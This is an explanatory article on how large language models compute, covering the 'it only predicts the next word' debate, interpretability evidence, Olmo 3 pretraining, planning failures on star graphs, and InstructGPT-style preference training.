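# Next-token prediction, preference training and the internal algorithms of large language models: what is and is not understood

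## How a language model computes, and what the dispute about prediction is about

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The model contains a neural network, which amounts to a very long series of multiplications and additions. The constants in that arithmetic are the network's weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set these billions of weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs scored well.

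Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text and code and adjust its weights so that whatever comes next gets a higher probability. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debate, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the resulting base model as "highly capable but hardly useful" because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the base model further on examples of good answers. They then train it on people's judgments of which response is better, which is called preference training.

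Neither stage specifies how the network should compute its output. Someone who objects that a language model "only predicts the next word" is therefore right about pretraining, but has not explained how the model makes its predictions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, study this question, and their results are hard to understand without some knowledge of how the model is built.

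### One sentence through the network

If a sentence begins "The keys to the cabinet", the next word should be a plural verb such as "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

The network receives text as tokens rather than letters. A fixed procedure first cuts the text into these tokens, which are words, word pieces or symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually make one token each. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use because it is small enough to study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

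The network then looks up each token's row in a large table of learned numbers. In GPT-2 small, each row is a vector, or list, of 768 numbers. It can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions, where different directions can represent different properties. The vector for "cabinet" starts out the same in every text, and the network adds a second vector to mark the token's position.

Each position in the sentence carries a running vector, called the residual stream. The network consists of layers (twelve in GPT-2 small), and each layer reads the stream and adds a vector to it. The final vector at a position is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers added, so researchers can examine what a particular component contributed. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training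 ends.

Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 144, move information between positions. At "cabinet", a head multiplies the residual stream by learned weights to produce a query vector. It also produces a key vector (unrelated to the word "keys" in the sentence) at each position it can draw on, which in models that generate text means the current position and earlier ones. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets, and the weights sum to one. The head then uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream at "cabinet". If the query matches subject nouns, most of the weight falls on "keys", and the information that the subject is plural reaches "cabinet", where the network needs it to predict the next word.

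After the heads, each layer has a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. Its hidden units are called neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 per layer. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream. Its output stays near zero when the sum is low and rises with the sum when it is high. This output scales a fixed vector that the block adds back to the stream, so a neuron works like a graded if-then rule. Networks seem to store more properties than they have neurons, in overlapping directions, so a single neuron may not stand for one recognisable property. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property, and for circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation.

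When the last layer has finished, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by another table and obtains one score for each token in the vocabulary. To turn scores into probabilities it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of token i = e^(score of i) / sum of e^(score of j) over all tokens j

Suppose "are" scores 9 and "is" scores 6. The difference is 3, so "are" is e³, or about 20, times as probable as "is". A program outside the network usually divides the scores by a setting called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the difference doubles to 6, and "are" becomes about 400 times as probable. The program then draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again for the next one.

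The network makes one pass through its layers for each token, and some problems need more successive steps than one pass allows. Millière and Buckner explain that a model can solve a larger class of problems if it first writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, because each new pass can use the text produced by earlier passes.

This account is complete in the sense that anyone with the weights could do the arithmetic on paper and get the same probabilities. But it does not explain why "are" got the highest probability. The network may have identified the subject of the sentence, or it may have applied a cruder rule, such as making the verb agree with the first noun, and the list of operations looks the same either way.

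### Objective, output and algorithm

"It only predicts the next word" combines three claims. The first is about the training objective (developers adjusted the weights to make the next token more probable), the second is about the output format (the network emits scores for one token at a time), and the third is about the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. The first is true of pretraining and the second is true of nearly all current models, but neither determines which algorithm the weights carry out.

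Two machines can make the same predictions by different methods. Suppose each must continue the text "37 + 48 =" with 85. One could look up the answer in a table of all ten thousand pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The other could add 7 and 8, write down 5, carry 1, and add the tens. Both would get every two-digit sum right, but they would differ on "137 + 48", which is not in the table. To tell them apart, one has to test sums outside the table or examine the machines' internal workings.

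Kelly makes the same point in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, using the vision scientist David Marr's view that an information-processing system needs explaining at separate levels: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and its physical medium. For language models, the problem and the hardware are well understood, but the representations and procedures mostly are not. Kelly writes that calling these systems pattern matchers is like calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river runs where it does. Millière and Buckner call this mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason, because developers pretrain it to reduce its prediction error. The inference overlooks post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of it.

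The objective still matters. Kelly grants that several familiar failures follow from it fairly directly, including a tendency towards probable wording when the accurate answer is improbable, and worse performance on rare variants of common tasks. The architecture also sets limits, some of which theorists have proved. A great many algorithms could satisfy the constraints that the objective and architecture impose. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) complained in *Position* that surprisingly few studies had examined which algorithms models use, and that the findings remained fragmentary. They use "algorithm" in the ordinary sense of a finite set of operations for turning inputs into outputs, as we do here.

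### The octopus, the parrot and the replies

The best-known sceptical argument comes from a 2020 article by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is good at statistics, and in time it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then a bear approaches the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it has nothing to connect the words to.

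Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, since meaning relates form to something outside language, which the training text does not contain. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, describes language models as stitching together word sequences from their training data by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper concerns other matters, including environmental impact and hidden biases, but the phrase "stochastic parrots" spread more widely than the rest.

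Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, has since explained that the phrase was meant to name an error in logic (Mitchell 2026, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*). People associate fluent language with intelligence, so when models produce fluent language, people infer that the models are intelligent. She is right that this inference fails, but the fact that fluency can mislead is also no reason to think that models have nothing more than fluency.

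The octopus argument does not depend on any view about algorithms. Bender and Koller would deny that the octopus had learned what "stick" means however sophisticated the procedure inside its head, so discoveries about the inside of a network cannot refute them on their own. Such discoveries can refute a different, more mechanical claim that is often grouped with theirs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes this deflationary view, on which a language model counts how often sequences of words occur together, at enormous scale, much as older programs counted how often "dog" or "cat" followed "The best pet is a". In the extreme case, the model would be the philosopher Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that converses by looking up its replies in a giant table.

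Millière and Buckner set out philosophers' main replies to the octopus argument. Some hold that words refer to things through chains of use that lead back to those things. If so, a model trained on human text may inherit the connection, as a person can refer to a historical figure while knowing almost nothing about them. Others hold that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, many of which are recorded in text. Dimitri Mollo and Millière propose that preference training is decisive, because it selects internal states for helping to produce factually correct answers and so ties those states to the world. Each reply depends on a theory of meaning, and none of those theories is settled.

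Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have both argued that predicting text very well requires modelling whatever produced it. Sutskever gives the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. To predict the name reliably, a system has to work out who did it. This is a good argument about perfect prediction, but real models predict imperfectly. Training settles on whatever lowers the error, which might be a grasp of the plot or just the pattern that the culprit is rarely the first suspect. How much modelling a given level of accuracy requires is an empirical question, and the answer is probably different for novels and arithmetic.

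In 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander made a different argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argued that prediction is the process that shapes a language model, and that we can't infer from this what the model does when it runs. Evolution optimised humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. A child may learn addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but the child still just adds. The argument seems right, but it shows only that "merely a predictor" is a bad argument against thinking in machines, not that machines think. Alexander himself says only that the inside of a model "probably"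 looks like a model of the world.

Beckmann and Queloz try to replace the yes-or-no question of whether models understand. They define understanding as a grasp of connections and distinguish three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when one internal feature unites different presentations of the same thing, such as the phrase "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and a photograph of an orange bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links features into facts and keeps track of changes, and principled understanding when a compact circuit replaces many memorised cases. The higher tiers do not displace the lower ones, so a single network can hold verbatim memories, word-sequence statistics, rough heuristics and general rules side by side. Beckmann and Queloz therefore propose asking which of these the network uses on a given task. Readers who think understanding requires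 consciousness, or contact with the world, will reject their definition, but they can still ask about mechanisms, and that question is more tractable than the dispute over what understanding requires.

### What the mathematical results show

Saying that a language model "merely" predicts the next token can no longer mean that it is incapable. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts the six months in which this became clear. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and in October it released hundreds of results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof, which he produced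 with Anthropic's model Claude, consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several separate checkers had accepted the proof. Aaronson meant the title of *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as a joke, and had to add a note for readers who took it seriously.

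A literal table of stored replies cannot explain these results, because nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. The results reveal much less about how the model did find the proof. A Lean certificate concerns only the finished proof, and the same file would pass the same checks whatever procedure had produced it. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that an exceptionally able mathematician guided the model for months, which makes it hard to say how much of the method was Claude's. An automatic checker also helps. By rejecting bad attempts, it lets a mediocre method go further than it otherwise would, although blind guessing would not produce a proof this long even with a strict checker.

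Researchers who accept the results disagree about how models achieve them. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published before the Riemann proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would, and cites its written chain of thought as evidence. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects the model is doing "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching. In his view, the intermediate text serves mainly to prompt a useful continuation.

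A model's written reasoning does not settle the matter, because it may not record the model's computation. Kambhampati's laboratory replaced a model's correct reasoning traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University found that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. In a study of open models solving mathematics questions, between 30% and 60% of the written steps had minimal causal effect on the answer. Researchers on both sides told Quanta Magazine that such findings may not carry over to the newest systems. Even if they do not, a chain of thought is itself an output that needs to be explained.

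### Grades of evidence

If we can't identify the algorithm from the objective or from successful output, we need other evidence, and the available kinds differ considerably in strength. We can compare them using the sentence about the keys.

The weakest evidence is behaviour. A researcher gives the network "The keys to the cabinet" and checks whether "are" gets a higher probability than "is". Success shows that the network does not simply match the verb to the nearest noun, and many similar tests can exclude many similar shortcuts. But researchers can exclude only the shortcuts they have thought of, and the training text may have contained the test. Controlling the training data helps. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which models trained only on sentences with the subject and verb side by side also handled sentences with many words between them. They also warn against reading too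 much into failure, since a system can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and, in this example, predicts whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The probe may also be detecting something other than what the researcher thinks. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that appeared to detect whether a statement was true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements, so they were not detecting truth in general.

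Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by removing, adding or swapping part of an activation and observing the effect on the output. When Karim Lasri and colleagues erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, its verb agreement got worse, which is good evidence that the model had been relying on that information. Interventions can also help locate the source of a mistake. If a model wrongly produces a plural verb, and a probe shows that it has represented the subject as plural, the researcher can change that one property to singular. If the model then produces the correct verb, the error very likely came from how it represented the subject's number.

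One weakness of interventions is that they can push a network into states it would never reach by itself. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz rightly take this as a demonstration that the feature causally affects the model's output. But the effect at that strength is only a rough guide to what the feature ordinarily does. Smaller changes, with effects that a researcher predicted in advance, would be more convincing. Showing that one part matters also doesn't explain the rest of the computation.

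A complete reverse engineering would state the whole algorithm, assign each step to particular components, and predict what the network does on inputs that researchers had not examined while working it out. Little work gets that far. One of the most detailed analyses of GPT-2 small traced how it picks out the indirect object of a sentence to 26 attention heads in seven groups, each with its own role, and Kelly observes that even the most detailed analyses of this sort leave substantial parts of the computation unexplained. New predictions matter because it is easy to fit an explanation to cases one has already seen. For example, one could claim that a network completes "The keys to the cabinet" by giving the verb the same number, singular or plural, as the first noun. This fits the example, but it also implies that the network should prefer "is" after "Near the cabinet the keys", which anyone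 can test by running the sentence.

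## Pretraining an open model: what next-token prediction asks for

The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the text they train on, so pretraining is easier to follow in a model whose developers publish everything. One such model is Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues describe it in *Olmo 3* (2025), and they released the training text, the code and snapshots of the weights from every stage. Few "open" models are released this fully. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) reviewed 41 releases and classed 27 as merely "open-weight", none of which came with training code or with data that outsiders could reconstruct. This section uses Olmo 3 because it is a plain transformer, the design described in the previous section, and its data are unusually well documented. Newer fully open models exist, such as *Apertus 1.5* (2026),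 which also handles material other than text.

The model comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, the documentation for a later related model, lists 64 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers for the 32-billion-weight version, compared with 12 layers and 768 numbers in GPT-2 small.

### The text

Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They discarded spam, text in languages other than English and pages full of repetition, which left 38.8 billion documents, and removing duplicates cut this to 9.7 billion. They then added other sources and arrived at this mix:

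| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 6.89% |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.56% |
| Papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

The developers chose these proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, fitting a formula that predicted performance from the proportions, and picking the mixture with the best predicted score. They had only 137 billion tokens of code, so the network saw much of it about three times. "Predict the next token" is therefore an incomplete description of the task unless it also specifies which text the tokens come from.

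The smaller model trained on all 5.93 trillion tokens and the larger on 5.5 trillion. Both then went through two shorter stages: midtraining on 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question answering, and long-context extension on another 50 or 100 billion, many from long documents. The midtraining text included instructions with answers and worked reasoning, so even the base model had been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before preference training began. For the larger model, all this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised processors.

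### The loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network is predicting. For a text of T tokens, x₁ to x_T, that number is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/T) × sum over t of log p(x_t given x₁, …, x_{t−1})

The loss is the average, over the text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next. If the network gave the true token a probability of 0.25, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25 = 1.386 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or 2 bits with logarithms to base 2. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6 nats. Researchers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. An average loss of 1.386 nats gives a perplexity of 4, so the network does as well on average as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens.

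The lowest possible loss is usually above zero, because people do not always write the same thing next. Suppose a context continues with "are" 90% of the time and "were" 10% of the time. A network that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.325 nats. If it gives "are" 0.99 and "were" 0.01, the average rises to 0.470, because the loss is much larger when "were" appears. The loss is therefore lowest when the network's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. To minimize it, the network must also predict a popular misconception as often as people write it.

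Lower loss also means better compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same network. With arithmetic coding, the sender can transmit each token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that token, and the receiver can run the network to decode the message. At 2 bits per token, a thousand tokens take about 250 bytes. The receiver also needs the network, which for Olmo 3 is many gigabytes, so the method is impractical for a single short message. *Words as Difference Makers* (Pietsch, 2026) presents Ilya Sutskever's argument about predictions like the one in the detective novel as a claim about compression. In those terms, a deep regularity counts for more than spelling or stock phrases only if it saves more bits.

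### How the weights change

The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. Training improves the predictions by gradient descent. For every weight, a procedure called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with new text.

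The calculation starts at the output scores. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token was the true one. If "are" was correct and had a probability of 0.25, its slope is −0.75, so the update raises its score. A wrong token with a probability of 0.6 has a slope of +0.6, so its score goes down. Backpropagation then uses these slopes to compute the slope for each weight in the network. Training for the larger Olmo 3 model averaged the weight slopes over about 8 million tokens before each update, with roughly 690,000 updates in pretraining.

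Pietsch compares this to running experiments, varying the circumstances to see what makes a difference. Across enough text, changing "keys" to "key" changes the verb, while changing "cabinet" to "drawer" does not, and the updates gradually reflect this. That seems a fair account of what a model can learn from varied text, but not of the algorithm that results.

During training, the network always sees the true text so far, even where it would have predicted something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing. It makes training efficient because the network can predict the next token at thousands of positions in a single pass (8,192 for Olmo 3) instead of generating tokens one at a time. When the finished model generates text, however, it must continue from its own output.

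### Scaling laws

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls along smooth curves as developers increase the number of weights, the amount of text or the amount of computation. The curves are power laws, so each tenfold increase multiplies the loss by roughly the same factor. If the exponent were 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase would cut the loss by about 11%. According to Pietsch, the relationship with computation held over eight orders of magnitude.

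Later work at DeepMind, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers now use far more tokens per weight because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, and the smaller on about 850. The curves also depend on the network's design. Ai2 (2026) reports that Olmo Hybrid, which replaces some attention with another mechanism, reached Olmo 3's accuracy on a broad knowledge test with 49% fewer tokens.

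Scaling laws are still useful for planning, but they are best at predicting loss. Small models often score at chance on mathematics and code, so Ettinger and colleagues based their early decisions on the models' loss on correct answers, which improves well before the test scores do.

### Features with no use for the next token

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains why networks trained this way also compute things that don't help predict the very next token. In one of its toy tasks, each text is ten random letters from an alphabet of three, followed by ten copies of whichever letter was most frequent. While the letters are random, knowing the most frequent one so far doesn't help predict the next. A network could, without losing accuracy, ignore the count until it has to predict the eleventh letter, but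 trained networks represent it earlier.

Rofin and colleagues identify three routes by which training can create a feature at a given position:

- **Direct learning:** the feature helps predict the next token, so the error on that token strengthens it. This happens in the second half of the text.
- **Precaching:** attention heads at later positions read from earlier ones. When the network gets the eleventh letter wrong, backpropagation therefore sends corrections through attention to the activations at, say, the fifth letter, and the network learns to prepare information there.
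- **Circuit sharing:** the network uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute the count in the second half, it will tend to compute it in the first half too.

To separate the routes, they pick one position and layer and calculate the gradient twice, once normally and once with the activation there treated as a constant, so that no correction passes through it. The difference between the two results is the direct part for the next-token error and the precached part for later errors. The gradient that remains when the activation is held constant is the shared part. The three parts add up exactly to the whole gradient.

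They used the split in two ways. In some training runs they removed a route, either by blocking corrections between positions or by giving early and late positions separate weights. In others they trained a network normally, fitted a probe for the feature, and retrained the network from the same starting point on the same data in the same order. At every update of the second run they measured how far each part of the gradient moved the feature towards its final form.

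On the toy task, the count was hardest to read in the first half when both precaching and circuit sharing were removed. Networks without precaching could not learn a harder version, in which the second half repeats the letter that most often followed an A. In this version, one layer has to mark the letters that come after an A before another can collect them, and the mark by itself never helps predict a next letter.

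Rofin and colleagues also trained a network on random Othello games, written as lists of moves. They called a square useful if changing the colour of its piece would change which moves are legal next. Probes recovered the useful squares more accurately, but could also recover the others. For the other squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero, and circuit sharing contributed more than precaching. These results come from a single training run and the 16 central squares, so the exact sizes of the contributions may not replicate.

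For language, they trained small models on simple children's stories. Models trained without precaching had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for normal models (a perplexity of about 27 compared with 13), but they represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well. Precaching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far through the story a passage was.

Retraining Gemma 2, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, would have taken too much compute, so Rofin and colleagues instead deleted features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features that mostly affected the next prediction, and those that mostly affected later ones, were more often related to code or formal structure. Surprisingly, the features with the most delayed effects were less useful than others for guessing tokens up to five places ahead. Rofin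 and colleagues conclude that look-ahead of this kind is not deliberate preparation and arises mostly because what helps with the next token happens to help with later ones. That fits their data, but they used a simple linear predictor on one fairly small model, which could miss planning that takes a more complicated form.

### A shortcut that defeats planning

Critics often say that a next-token predictor cannot plan because its mistakes accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, reply that these errors are a problem with carrying out a plan, and that a program that checks the output and backtracks might fix them. They are more worried that training on true prefixes can fail to teach the model the plan in the first place.

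They showed this on star-shaped graphs, with several arms extending from a centre. Suppose the centre is 17, one arm runs through 4 and 52 to 9, and the other runs through 31 and 8 to 60. The network receives the connections in random order, along with the centre and the goal, 60. It must output the path 17, 31, 8, 60.

Only the choice of 31 is difficult. During training, the network is given the correct "17, 31" when it predicts 8, so it can look up the connection that starts at 31. It can predict every later node this way without using the goal, and once it does, training on those nodes no longer helps it learn to plan. It can then learn to plan only from the error on the first choice, and that error doesn't fall when the method is only partly correct. If the method had four steps and each could use any of ten operations, there would be 10,000 combinations, and perhaps only one would work.

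Bachmann and Nagarajan trained networks on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, the same as picking an arm at random. When the researchers supplied a wrong first node, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, which is good evidence that they had learned the shortcut. Writing the answers backwards made the task far easier, since every node except the centre has only one node leading into it. The network could therefore represent a solution, but ordinary training didn't find it. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduced the chance-level result.

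More recent models do better, but still fail when the arms are long enough. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) asked models for only the first node and did not let them write out any reasoning. A small transformer trained from scratch managed arms of three nodes but failed at four. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five, and GPT-5.4, with examples in its prompt and its reasoning switched off, reached seven. The test was lenient, because a model passed at a given length if it was reliably above chance for at least one number of arms. The small transformer's success is compatible with the earlier "complete failure", because Bachmann and Nagarajan's arms had at least four nodes beyond the centre, although Xu and colleagues present it as a correction.

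Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on arms of five nodes could handle eight, although models trained directly on eight never did better than chance. Discovering the method seems to be harder than running it. The models they trained to write out the backward steps solved arms of twenty nodes after only 20 updates. Written reasoning has limits too. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), OpenAI's o3 found at most 10% of paths on much larger graphs that required looking 300 or more steps ahead.

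### Changing the objective

Developers can also change the loss. In multi-token prediction, the network predicts the next k tokens at once from the same true prefix, and training averages the loss over all k:

L_k = −(1/T) × sum over t of (1/k) × sum over m from 1 to k of log p_m(x_{t+m} given x₁, …, x_t)

Here p_m is the probability from a separate output for the token m places ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, 2026) used only the first output when generating, so their finished models still wrote one token at a time. On stars with two arms, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50% however much data they used. Predicting one extra token raised it to 100%. On a logic puzzle that asks for values satisfying a list of conditions, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%, though the gain on an arithmetic puzzle was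 under five percentage points.

Weakening the shortcut explains only part of the benefit, because the method also helped on branching trees where the shortcut does not work. Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, the extra prediction gives the first layer its own signal to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the node before the goal.

Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 among the leading models that use multi-token prediction, so "trained to predict the next token" is slightly inaccurate for some models' pretraining. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token objectives made small models worse at predicting the immediate next token in children's stories.

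### When the right answer is improbable

The star graphs are hard even with plentiful examples. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues examined a different consequence of the objective: models may do worse when the correct answer is unlikely as text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule works equally well for any message, but the models were much more accurate when the decoded message was a probable sentence. They also handled the shift of 13, which is common online, better than rarer shifts.

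For example, suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the right message over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary message is 100 times as probable as a piece of English text. If the model combines the two ratios, it will favour the wrong message by 5 to 1. If its decoding favoured the right message by a million to one, the difference in prior probability would hardly matter. Better models should therefore show a smaller effect, though they may still have the same underlying preference for probable text.

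McCoy and colleagues found roughly this in 2024 when they tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was much more accurate, but the probability of the answer still made a difference. Evidence on later models is more indirect. *CipherBank* (2025) reports frequent mistakes with names on some harder ciphers. This fits, since names are hard to guess from context, but the way the model splits them into tokens could also explain the mistakes. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) uses a cleaner design to measure preferences among the shifts themselves. It presents random strings, for which all 26 shifts are equally plausible, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

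### Equal loss, different algorithms

Two networks can have nearly the same average loss and still differ in important ways. If their predictions differ on one token in a million, and one network's loss is 10 nats higher there, their average losses differ by only 0.00001 nats. Ai2 observes in *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) that benchmark scores also reveal little about the particular strengths of hybrid models, and therefore compares Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid token by token.

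Even a token-by-token comparison can't distinguish two algorithms that always give the same answer. A model can solve a star graph by following every arm outwards from the centre and keeping the one that ends at the goal, or by starting at the goal and tracing the connections back to the centre. Both methods put all the probability on the right node, so their losses are identical on every graph.

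Xu and colleagues examined attention in their small transformer to see which method it had learned. With three or more arms, successful networks concentrated attention on the correct path, moving from the goal towards the centre through successive layers, which suggests that they traced the path backwards. With two arms, attention was spread evenly, and the researchers suggest the network may have checked one arm and chosen the other by elimination. Attention patterns show where a network gets information but not how it uses it, so confirming either account would require an intervention, such as altering what a head reads from one connection and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

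## InstructGPT and its successors: refining a model with rated responses

OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion weights, to write a short story in French about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story prompts. This is a sensible prediction, because the request could easily come from a list of writing exercises. After further training, a version of the same network wrote the story. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, call the retrained models InstructGPT. Their method has three steps, and developers still use versions of it.

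### Demonstrations, rankings and reinforcement learning

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, whom it chose with a screening test. They supplied two kinds of data:

| Step | Training prompts | What the contractors supplied | What the step trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | about 13,000 | a good response to each prompt | the language model |
| Rankings | about 33,000 | an ordering of 4 to 9 responses | a separate reward model |
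| Reinforcement learning | about 31,000 | nothing new | the language model |

The first step uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on the demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on them for 16 passes. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but further passes still improved people's ratings of its responses.

In the second step, contractors ranked several responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The researchers used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model with 6 billion weights. They had replaced its last table so that it produced one number for a whole response instead of a score for every token.

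In the third step, the language model writes a response to a new prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the tokens of the response more probable if it scored better than expected, and less probable if it scored worse. Unlike in pretraining, the model learns from text it wrote itself, so there is no true next token to compare its predictions with. The researchers ran 256,000 of these trials, about eight per prompt.

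Contractors preferred the responses of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, with 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good behaviour. This drop suggests that GPT-3 could already do some of what the training brought out. The small amount of computation used in the training also suggests this. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

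The result measures which responses people prefer, and they can prefer a small model's responses even if it doesn't contain more knowledge. On a test of common misconceptions, the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size, although the larger InstructGPT models were more truthful than GPT-3 models of their size.

### Turning comparisons into a score

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give each a consistent mark. To get marks from comparisons, the researchers used a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. If responses A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

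probability that a rater prefers A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the rule that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, applied to two responses. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing. OpenAI fixed the zero point by giving the contractors' own demonstrations an average reward of 0.

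The reward model's loss on a pair is −log sigmoid(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other). If it scores response A 1 higher than response B, the loss is 0.31 nats if the rater chose A and 1.31 nats if the rater chose B. The reward model is therefore also a predictor, but of raters' choices instead of text.

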